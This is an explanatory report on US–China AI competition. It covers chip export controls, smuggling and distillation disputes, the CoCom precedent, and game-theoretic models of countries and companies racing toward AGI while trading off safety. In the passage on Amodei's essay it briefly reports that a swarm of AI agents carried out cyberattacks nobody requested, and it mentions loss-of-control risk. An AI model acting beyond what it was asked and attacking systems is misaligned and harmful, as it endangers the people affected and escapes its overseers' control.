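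Others broke the rules outright. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of chips) that reached Huawei through intermediaries. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates that these were enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which means many of Huawei's supposedly Chinese chips used dies made in Taiwan. Smugglers also moved finished Nvidia chips. The think tank AEI's account of a congressional hearing mentions a single smuggling case worth $2.5 billion. In December 2024 the US added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which now limit Huawei more than its supply of dies does.

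In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and Nvidia sold none there in the quarter that ended in July, as Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports. The administration relaxed the rule that summer. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said sales had to resume so that China would restart shipments of materials vital to American supply chains, according to SemiAnalysis. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

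The December 2025 decision to license the H200 went much further, because that chip is powerful enough for serious training. In a hypothetical scenario for 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials were turning the chips away.

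Chinese companies could get around all these rules without smuggling by renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia or elsewhere and using them over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an estimate that such access would equal a million H100s in 2026, roughly twelve times the capacity of Horinger, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. The rule is too recent to have affected any released model. Its success will depend on whether cloud companies can identify a Chinese customer that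 rents through a firm registered in another country.

### The dispute over distillation

Chinese developers can also learn from American models directly. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of their models' outputs to build rival models.

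On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Chinese officials had reportedly defended the practice in July talks with the United States as a standard technique, which it is. The American complaint is that the companies took AI models' answers without permission and on a huge scale.

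Nobody has established how much distillation helps Chinese developers. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency that it was one factor among several, though both sides have an interest in the answer they gave.

Figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 suggest that the importance of training on American models' answers varies by company. Anthropic traced more than 13 million suspicious exchanges with its Claude models to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Those 150,000 exchanges are unlikely to explain most of what DeepSeek can do, although a small set of well-chosen answers can be valuable and DeepSeek may have used other companies' models too.

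Distillation also changes what the gap in months means. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capabilities China develops itself from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. A developer that depends on copying may stay six months behind a fast leader, but it will not necessarily catch up if the leader slows down, because it will have less to copy. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and American companies could do something about it. The gap on the Artificial Analysis ranking widened this autumn during a crackdown on distillation, but American companies were also releasing much better models, so the timing is weak evidence that the crackdown widened the gap.

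### China's own controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. AsiaOne reports that the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable and says one aim is to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

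American controls mostly keep inputs such as chips from reaching China, while the Chinese draft would limit the transfer of know-how abroad. Strict rules would slow the spread of China's open-weight models in other countries, but the draft's exemption for public technology mostly avoids this for now. The draft would also let Beijing legally block future releases if Chinese models become so good that the government would rather not share them.

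### Bought time or a spur to self-sufficiency?

Supporters of the controls argue that they protect a lead democracies need. Anthropic says the United States and its allies already have a very strong position and mainly need to avoid wasting it. Parrack argues that compute will matter more as AI takes over research, because a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. On this view, the United States could slow down for safety and still stay ahead.

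Parrack also considers how this could fail. China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If four American companies split a ninefold advantage equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much compute as a single Chinese project. Export controls could also break down during the slowdown. And the extra time they provide helps safety only if developers use it for safety work, which no export rule requires.

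Critics reply that the export controls created the competitor they were meant to prevent. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes how the loss of American chips led Chinese developers to use domestic ones, first for running models and then for some training. Huawei had trouble winning these customers before the controls. According to Epoch AI, Chinese chips come with unstable, poorly documented software, and developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. Once the controls cut off American chips, Huawei gained customers who had to help it fix its software.

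This has had some effect. In 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek still ran its models mostly on Western hardware. According to TechNode, DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. But a Huawei executive's claim in 2025 that Chinese firms had largely overcome the American curbs is hard to reconcile with the output figures above. Beijing had been subsidizing chipmaking for years before 2022, so it would have sought self-sufficiency even without the curbs, though perhaps less urgently.

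The controls have therefore made China more determined to build its own chips but less able to do so. So far the second effect has mattered more, mainly because of restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese toolmakers catch up.

The damage to trust is harder to measure, and loosening the rules does not seem to repair it. A Chinese company that has seen Washington ban a chip, permit it and then take a share of the price cannot rely on American supply. Selling H200s is therefore a doubtful compromise, because the United States gives up some of its compute lead while Beijing keeps its reasons to replace Nvidia.

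### The precedent of CoCom

Western governments ran a similar embargo against the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in Paris in 1950 and closed in 1994. Its members eventually included Japan, Australia and most of NATO. They agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item generally had to ask the others for an exception. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and any member could block a decision.

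Companies evaded Cold War export controls, as they evade chip controls now. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. American officials were furious when they discovered the sale, because it threatened the US Navy's ability to track Soviet submarines.

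Historians give CoCom modest credit. *Western Economic Warfare* (Adler-Karlsson, 1968) concluded that the early embargo did little to slow Soviet economic growth or weaken the Soviet military. *Economic Containment* (Mastanduno, 1992) distinguishes broad attempts to damage the Soviet economy, which divided the allies, from a narrower embargo on militarily important goods, which they could sustain. The narrower embargo worked better when the United States followed its own rules. In the 1970s it became the member that asked for the most exceptions, and its allies grew less willing to give up sales.

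Computing is the closest Cold War parallel. *Chip War* (Miller, 2022) describes how Soviet planners chose to copy American chips with the help of spies and smugglers. They obtained many designs and machines but stayed years behind, because the Americans had moved on by the time a copy worked and stolen machines came without spare parts or expert advice. The embargo, central planning and the lack of a large civilian market all made copying harder, and historians cannot neatly separate their effects.

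China has the civilian market that the Soviet Union lacked, and it makes goods the West needs, so it can retaliate. Lutnick's explanation for resuming chip sales suggests it has done so successfully. But the most advanced chips depend on a few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States, which makes the chips easier to control than milling machines were.

The United States also has no equivalent of CoCom today. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and leaves licensing decisions to each government. Washington has instead pressed allies one by one and claimed authority over foreign products made with American technology. Dutch and Japanese chip-toolmakers give up Chinese customers under this system, and their governments will find that harder to defend while Nvidia is allowed to sell H200s to China.

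## Why might two governments that both fear AGI race anyway?

Two governments can agree that AGI is dangerous and still race to build it. They may think that rushing adds only a little danger while greatly improving their chance of building it first. Or each may think that rushing is a mistake but expect the other to rush anyway. A rival's promise to slow down might stop a government that races only for fear of being left behind, but it would not stop one that thinks rushing is worth the risk.

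### RAND's two-country model

Abraham and colleagues separate these situations with a simple game. Two countries each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to speed up by taking resources away from reducing risks. One of them is certain to succeed. The first to arrive receives *A* and the other receives *B*. The model needs two more quantities:

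- *x* is the chance that a country arrives first if it keeps to the normal pace while its rival speeds up. It is less than one half.
- *c* is the cost to each country of an AGI built in haste, whether the harm comes from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers. Both countries pay it if either one speeds up.

If both countries move at the same pace, each has an even chance of arriving first. A country that speeds up alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, for an average gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Speeding up alone is worthwhile if that gain is greater than *c*.

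Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.2. The gain from racing alone is then 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, before subtracting *c*. The average payoffs depend on how costly haste is:

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races alone | 7.4 for the racer, 2.6 for its rival | 4.4 for the racer, −0.4 for its rival |
| Both race | 5 each | 2 each |

When *c* is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country does better by racing if its rival holds back (7.4 instead of 6), and also if its rival races (5 instead of 2.6). Both therefore race and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back. A treaty alone would not be enough, because each side would still gain by breaking it.

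When *c*, the harm from haste, is 4, the two governments face a coordination game. Racing alone leaves a government worse off than mutual restraint, so neither wants to race first. But if one races, the other does better by racing too, because it will suffer the harm from haste in any case. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each government expects the other to do. A government should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to do the same. That threshold is the gain from racing alone divided by *c*, or 2.4/4. If haste were ten times as harmful, the threshold would be 6 percent.

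In the model, *c* measures only the danger that haste adds, so a government can be very afraid of AGI and still have a small *c*. A government that thinks AGI would be almost as dangerous if built slowly may decide that it might as well be first. Governments have more reason to wait if they know how to use the extra time to make AGI safer.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the risks. If the countries disagree, one unworried government is enough to start a race. Suppose one country thinks *c* is 1 and the other thinks it is 4. The first will race regardless, and the second, knowing this, will race too. Governments are likely to disagree, because nobody can measure *c* and each will hear different advice about it.

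Other assumptions could make the model too pessimistic. A hasty developer might cause a small accident, provoke a public backlash and end up slower than its careful rival. The second country might also learn from the first's mistakes and gain more than the first did. In either case, governments would have less reason to hurry.

### Profits before AGI

Countries do not make this choice only once. In a repeated version of the game, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *p*, and in the meantime both countries earn money from less capable AI. Let *R* be what each earns in a round when both hold back, and *L* what a country earns when it races alone. If each country sticks to one strategy until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

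((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *R* − *L*.

When *c* is 4, fear of a hasty AGI favours restraint. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, a lone racer would need to earn an extra 1.6 per round for racing to be worthwhile. If the chance is only 10 percent, an extra 0.18 is enough. Ordinary profits can therefore tempt a government to race despite its fear of AGI, most easily when AGI seems far away. The sums investors have paid for shares in American developers suggest the temptation is large.

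Repeated interaction can also help prevent a race. Two countries might agree to hold back on the understanding that if either one races, both will race from then on. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this threat can work as long as both countries do better each round by holding back than by racing, as they might if racing mainly drove up the price of chips and engineers. But the threat is useless if neither country can detect a breach. It also weakens as AGI approaches, because a country that expects to win in the next round has little reason to fear later punishment.

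### What rivals know about each other

Knowing how far a rival has got can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the two countries are. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model states competing to deploy a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. Each state can improve its technology's performance by giving up some safety. States compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but cut more corners when they discover they are level.

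Emery-Xu and colleagues call a race "decisive" if a slight advantage in performance makes victory much more likely, and they found that decisive races are usually more dangerous. Openness about capabilities made races safer overall, except when they were highly decisive. People who expect an intelligence explosion believe that a lead of a few months could settle the race to AGI. If they are right, publishing accurate comparisons of American and Chinese models could make both sides more reckless whenever the gap looked small.

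An inspector can confirm that a country is obeying an agreed limit without necessarily revealing how close either country is to AGI. This gives the rival the reassurance about the country's behaviour that a coordination game requires. In practice, it is hard to check compliance without revealing progress, because someone who checks what a data centre is training will learn something about the model.

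The country that is behind may be the more dangerous one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard deploys the risky technology only once it has caught up. A capable laggard facing a very hostile rival is more likely to deploy it while still behind. China is plainly capable, so on this model, whether it would take that risk depends largely on how hostile its relationship with its rival becomes.

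### When a rival is about to deploy

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a later stage, when a country could deploy AGI and fears that its rival is about to do so. Suppose the winner takes everything. Let *V* be the value of AGI, π the chance that it turns out to be safe, *D* the damage to each country if it does not, and *I* the cost of building it. The two payoffs are then

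deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)*D*.

The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels out of the comparison. A country should deploy whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the disaster might be.

For example, let *V* be 3, π be 0.8, *I* be 1 and *D* be 20. Deploying first gives −2.6 and waiting gives −4, so a rational government deploys AGI even though it expects more harm than good from it. If *D* rises to 100, the payoffs become −18.6 and −20, and the government still deploys. Tan calls the range of cases in which this happens the "suicide region". This region grows as *D* grows, because a greater disaster lowers the expected payoff from deploying without making any government less willing to deploy.

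A government has a stronger incentive to race if it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent. With *D* at 20, getting there first reduces expected damage by 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is more than the cost of building. The government would then deploy even an AGI with no economic or military value. Under these assumptions, greater fear of AGI gives a government more reason to race.

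These results depend on Tan's assumption that if one country waits, its rival deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. If neither country deployed, both would get zero, which is better than −2.6. The harm from haste also cancels out in RAND's game once the rival is racing. Tan's model therefore shows how hard it is to stop a race once each side is convinced that the other won't stop. It doesn't show that fear of disaster can never prevent a race.

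The models give different predictions about the effect of a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows people how dangerous AI can be. Tan expects it to have little effect, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. In RAND's model, an accident that convinced both governments that haste was more dangerous than they had thought could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Such an accident would help most if it happened before either government thought the other was about to win.

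Tan prefers to change the payoffs. If the winner had to give half the benefits to the loser, neither would gain anything by being first. With the numbers above and *D* at 20, a share of about 44 percent would be enough to delay deployment until the two countries together could expect to benefit. Another option is to require a developer to post a large bond, which it would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. Both schemes need someone to enforce them. A country that had just gained the power to dominate its rival would have little reason to give up 44 percent of the benefits.

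### Could a moratorium be selfish?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium, or agreed halt, on superintelligence could serve each country's own interests, though moratoriums are often presented as a sacrifice for the common good. In its model, a safe victory has a value of 1, and a safe defeat has a value of 0 if the winner takes everything. Loss of control harms every country by an amount that can be much greater than 1. A country that races accepts a 15 percent chance of losing control if it wins, while one that pauses accepts none.

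Their formulas give clear thresholds for two evenly matched countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible:

- If loss of control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, both countries race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable.
- If it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each country pauses even if its rival races.

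A threshold of 8.9 is not high for anyone who thinks that loss of control could mean human extinction. The thresholds also fall if the winner's advantage is smaller or the countries are less sure that superintelligence is possible.

An uneven contest can produce a different result. Suppose one country has an 88 percent chance of winning if both move at the same pace, and loss of control is twice as bad as victory is good. The leader would rather pause, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard would rather race, because the leader's pause gives it a chance it would not otherwise have. American opponents of a unilateral pause fear this outcome.

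The "pause" in the model is more like extremely careful development than a ban. A country that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, with no risk of losing control. This partly explains why pausing can be worthwhile even against a rival that races. An evenly matched country that pauses keeps an 18 percent chance of building superintelligence first and safely, while one that stopped development entirely would have no chance of doing so.

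Roussel and colleagues also argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite open letters from scientists, opinion polls, and the safety institutes governments have set up since 2023. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and much of the polling they cite comes from the United States. Public concern has not reliably changed what leaders want. When American developers called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump called the idea a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). Chinese state media described it as an American strategy to contain China.

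### How people play the game

Real leaders may not behave like the players in these models. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of running 43 games of Intelligence Rising over four years. In this role-playing exercise, teams act as governments and AI companies and decide how to develop AI over a series of turns.

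Races between the teams tended to destabilize the simulated world. Players often negotiated international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team could lose its advantage to theft. Unexpected crises sometimes completely changed the course of a game. The facilitators came to see cooperation as crucial to avoiding catastrophe, although the players had strong incentives to compete.

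In the games, people who begin as rivals do try to negotiate, but this doesn't show whether the real contest is a prisoner's dilemma. Players who break an agreement might have wanted to cheat all along, or might have wanted to keep it but doubted that the others would. They also have far less at stake than governments do. The organizers wrote the rules and judged the results, so the need for cooperation in the games may partly reflect the organizers' own views of how AI works.

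### The case for seeking a lead

If restraint is hard to arrange between equals, a government may try to get ahead instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an influential series of essays. He expected superintelligence to follow soon after AGI and to give its owner a decisive military advantage, so he thought democracies had to build it first. He argued that a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, would let the United States spend some of that time on safety at the most dangerous stage. He doubted that a treaty between equals could last, because a country that broke it might gain a decisive advantage within months. He thought the United States should get clearly ahead and then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for restraint.

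Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar argument. When ChinaTalk asked how he could support export controls after warning about races, he said the two positions did not really conflict, and that he worried about the United States and China being equally matched.

The RAND model can show why a lead might help make mutual restraint stable. Suppose the United States would win 95 percent of the time if both countries moved at the same pace, and 85 percent of the time if it held back while China raced. By racing alone, China would raise its chance of winning from 5 to 15 percent. With *A* and *B* as before, that gain is worth 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, which is less than a *c* of 1. The United States would gain even less by racing alone. Mutual restraint would therefore be stable, although the same *c* produced a prisoner's dilemma when the countries were equal.

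In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei went further and called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of work could greatly reduce the risk. In RAND's model, this means that rushing gives up more safety than it used to, because researchers can do more with the extra time.

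The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Bauschard explains that, without that agreement, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

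The American lead leaves little time for a slowdown. Estimates of the lead range from about six to nine months, while Amodei hopes for a year or two. This explains why Anthropic wants both a slowdown and stricter controls on China. It has argued that action against chip smuggling and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

Some safety measures would delay American AI much less than a deliberate slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would reduce American progress by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, while the United States has a tenfold advantage in compute. If that is roughly right, competition with China is a poor excuse for skipping tests. The estimate does not show that the United States could stop for a year without losing its lead, although Parrack's argument about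 compute suggests that it could slow down.

### Whose lead, and who would spend it?

The United States as a whole holds the lead over China, but individual companies decide how fast to go. A company that slowed down for nine months would fall behind an American competitor long before a Chinese one caught up. This is why Amodei's plan requires companies to coordinate. Without that coordination, a larger national lead would only give American companies more time to race one another.

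One country's pursuit of a lead also affects what the other believes. Amodei's essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. China's commerce ministry called the proposal a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Beijing had good reason to be suspicious, since the plan would slow American AI while trying to keep China behind. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* explains that what one side considers a reasonable precaution can look like aggression to the other. In a coordination game, a policy that protects a country against betrayal can therefore make betrayal more likely.

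Bauschard adds that a commanding American lead might make China think its chance to act is running out, and so increase the danger of war. He also objects that Amodei's essay describes AI as something that might escape human control in one part and as an obedient tool of the Communist Party in another. Both could be true of different systems, or at different times. But the case for hurrying over caution is stronger the more likely AGI is to obey whoever builds it.

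Tan cites Amodei as someone who races because he believes competitors would be less careful. Amodei rejects that description of Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that the company's "race to the top" means setting an example that competitors feel pressure to follow, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He is blunter about countries, however, and says authoritarian states must not build AI first. He opposes a complete halt partly for that reason, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

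### Does racing defeat itself?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the same military advantage that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes the race more dangerous. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, its rivals would have a strong reason to stop that country from getting it, by force if necessary. A system powerful enough to defeat another great power would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. If they kept control, a few people would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home.

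On this view the contest is a trust dilemma, a kind of coordination game. Each country would prefer mutual restraint to winning a race, and would race only because it doubted that the other would hold back. The argument is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence to be both overwhelming and hard to control. It is weaker for someone who expects a large advantage that is easy to control, or who expects AGI to bring useful but limited gains. A race for limited gains would be less dangerous, though countries would also have less reason to run it.

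In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that advocates of racing underestimate its downsides and exaggerate its benefits (in RAND's terms, *c* is larger and *A* − *B* smaller than the racers suppose). In their view, racing would make nuclear relations less stable and leave safety researchers too little time to do useful work. Their case does not rely on a decisive advantage, and they doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser. They think cooperation, perhaps combined with carefully designed deterrence, could provide most of the benefits with much less risk.

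If these critics are right, two well-informed governments would both prefer restraint. But both governments also prefer restraint in RAND's model when *c* is 4, and they may still race. An American president who fully accepted the argument of *The Manhattan Trap* would still have to guess whether Xi Jinping accepted it too. The argument that racing is self-defeating helps most if both governments believe it and each knows that the other does.

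A bargain could make that guess less important by giving the laggard something to lose. In *The IAEA Solution*, another model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Neither needs an outside authority to enforce the bargain, because each loses the benefits by breaking it. But when the rewards of supremacy are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. A leader that tries to get as far ahead as possible before negotiating could therefore end up too far ahead for a deal to work.

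## In theory, how does competition between companies change what they spend on safety?

In most formal models, competition leads AI companies to take fewer precautions, or to develop AI faster than they would if they could agree on a pace. The effect is usually stronger when there are more companies and when being first matters more. Competition can instead lead companies to take more precautions against faults that customers notice, because a company that fixes them takes business from its rivals.

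These models resemble the two-country game but allow for more competitors and other remedies. For example, companies can merge, publish their findings or buy more compute, and one government can regulate many of them at once.

### Winning by taking fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, which depends on luck, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

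A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability usually determines who wins, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one time in *n* if there are *n*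 teams. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so

chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(*en*),

or zero if μ is at least *en*. More teams make the race more dangerous because a team with many rivals seldom wins. Its precautions therefore seldom matter, while cutting them improves its chances as much as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for better-informed teams. With μ at 1, the chance of disaster is:

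| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, which is an argument for joint projects and shared discoveries. The race is also safer when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind skips precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a great deal to who wins, more teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

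The finding about information seems to conflict with that of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who found openness dangerous only in highly decisive races. This is partly because the race in *Racing to the Precipice* is as decisive as possible. The highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can settle a close contest.

### More companies, more speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

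In the model, a company can expect to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of AGI is negative even for the company that builds it, yet all the companies keep racing.

Suppose, for example, that the winner gains 10 if its AGI is safe, a catastrophe costs every company 10, and haste has raised the chance of catastrophe to 60 percent. The winner's average payoff is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, and a loser's is −6. Every company would prefer that nobody build AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather be the winner. As Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a catastrophe would hurt a company even if it had stayed out of the race, so it loses little by entering and trying to win. Tan reaches a similar conclusion, but the cause there is a rival on the verge of deployment rather than a crowded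 market.

Competitive pressure would explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation but still spend billions on building it. A rule that binds every company relieves each one of the pressure to keep up. Critics suspect that established companies want rules to keep out newcomers, and an executive could have both motives.

In the model, limits on resources can also backfire. Giving each company more compute or money always brings AGI sooner. It increases the risk of catastrophe when there are many companies but reduces it when there are few, in which case a tax on compute could make AI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. This advice is hard to apply because nobody knows whether the industry's five or so serious contenders are few enough for extra resources to reduce the risk. Having fewer companies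 would also give each one more power.

### Would dearer compute make AI safer?

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies the price of compute more directly. In its model, companies buy compute and split it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a company's chance of winning, but it may also make the system harder to keep safe. The parameter θ measures how much harder.

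If the companies are identical, a higher price for compute makes disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β, where α measures how strongly safety responds to compute and β how strongly performance does. Suppose that quadrupling the compute used for either one doubles it, so that α and β are both 0.5 and the threshold is 1. If θ is 2, a company that quadruples its spending on both performance and safety halves its odds of avoiding a disaster, so cheaper compute is dangerous. If θ is 0.5, the same increase improves the odds by about 40 percent, so a higher price would make disaster more likely.

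Jensen and colleagues also considered discounts for a single company, like those cloud providers already give to favoured developers. A large enough discount makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured company can afford to be careful. A modest discount can have the opposite effect. Even if it goes to a company somewhat more cautious than its rivals, the rivals may spend less on safety to keep up. These patterns come from solving the model numerically for many combinations of values, and have not been proved to hold in general. They are still a reason to avoid giving the more responsible developer only modest support.

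### Putting numbers on the race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster companies advance AI when they compete than they would under a common rule. In the model, three companies pass through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and customers use the rest.

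Slower development makes AI safer in this model by giving safety researchers more months to learn before AI becomes most dangerous. It also has a cost, because existing systems carry some risk for as long as companies run them. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the "value of a month". A company will accept the delay only if that value reaches a certain hurdle, which has three parts:

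- **Impatience.** Profits are worth less if they come later. This sets the hurdle at 0.25 percent a month.
- **Shared risk.** A catastrophe would ruin all three companies, but each counts only its own loss. This triples the hurdle to 0.75 percent.
- **The contest.** A month's head start improves a company's odds of becoming the market leader. This adds another 7.5 percent.

In symbols, the hurdle is

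*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds against a rival, and π is the prize's share of what the industry will be worth at the end. With *N* at 3, *r* at 0.25 percent, κ at 7.5 percent and π at one half, the total is 8.25 percent. If one rule set the pace for everyone, the hurdle would be only 0.25 percent. The rule would take every company's losses into account, and the industry as a whole gains nothing from the contest, since one of the companies will win the prize at any pace.

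| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Best common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No contest, but no common rule | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took two of the inputs for racing, the 18 months and the 75 percent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research. The figures for the common rule are results of the model, but they depend on further assumptions, including that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan also assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, which would multiply it almost 3,000 times over 69 months. That growth would require someone to keep paying for more chips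 for years while AI hardly improved.

Gan also tried a lower starting risk, with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe from racing. A common rule then reduces the chance to 3.8 percent, so the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Companies would spend 0.72 percent of their compute on capability research, which by Gan's formula gives a takeoff of about 48 months.

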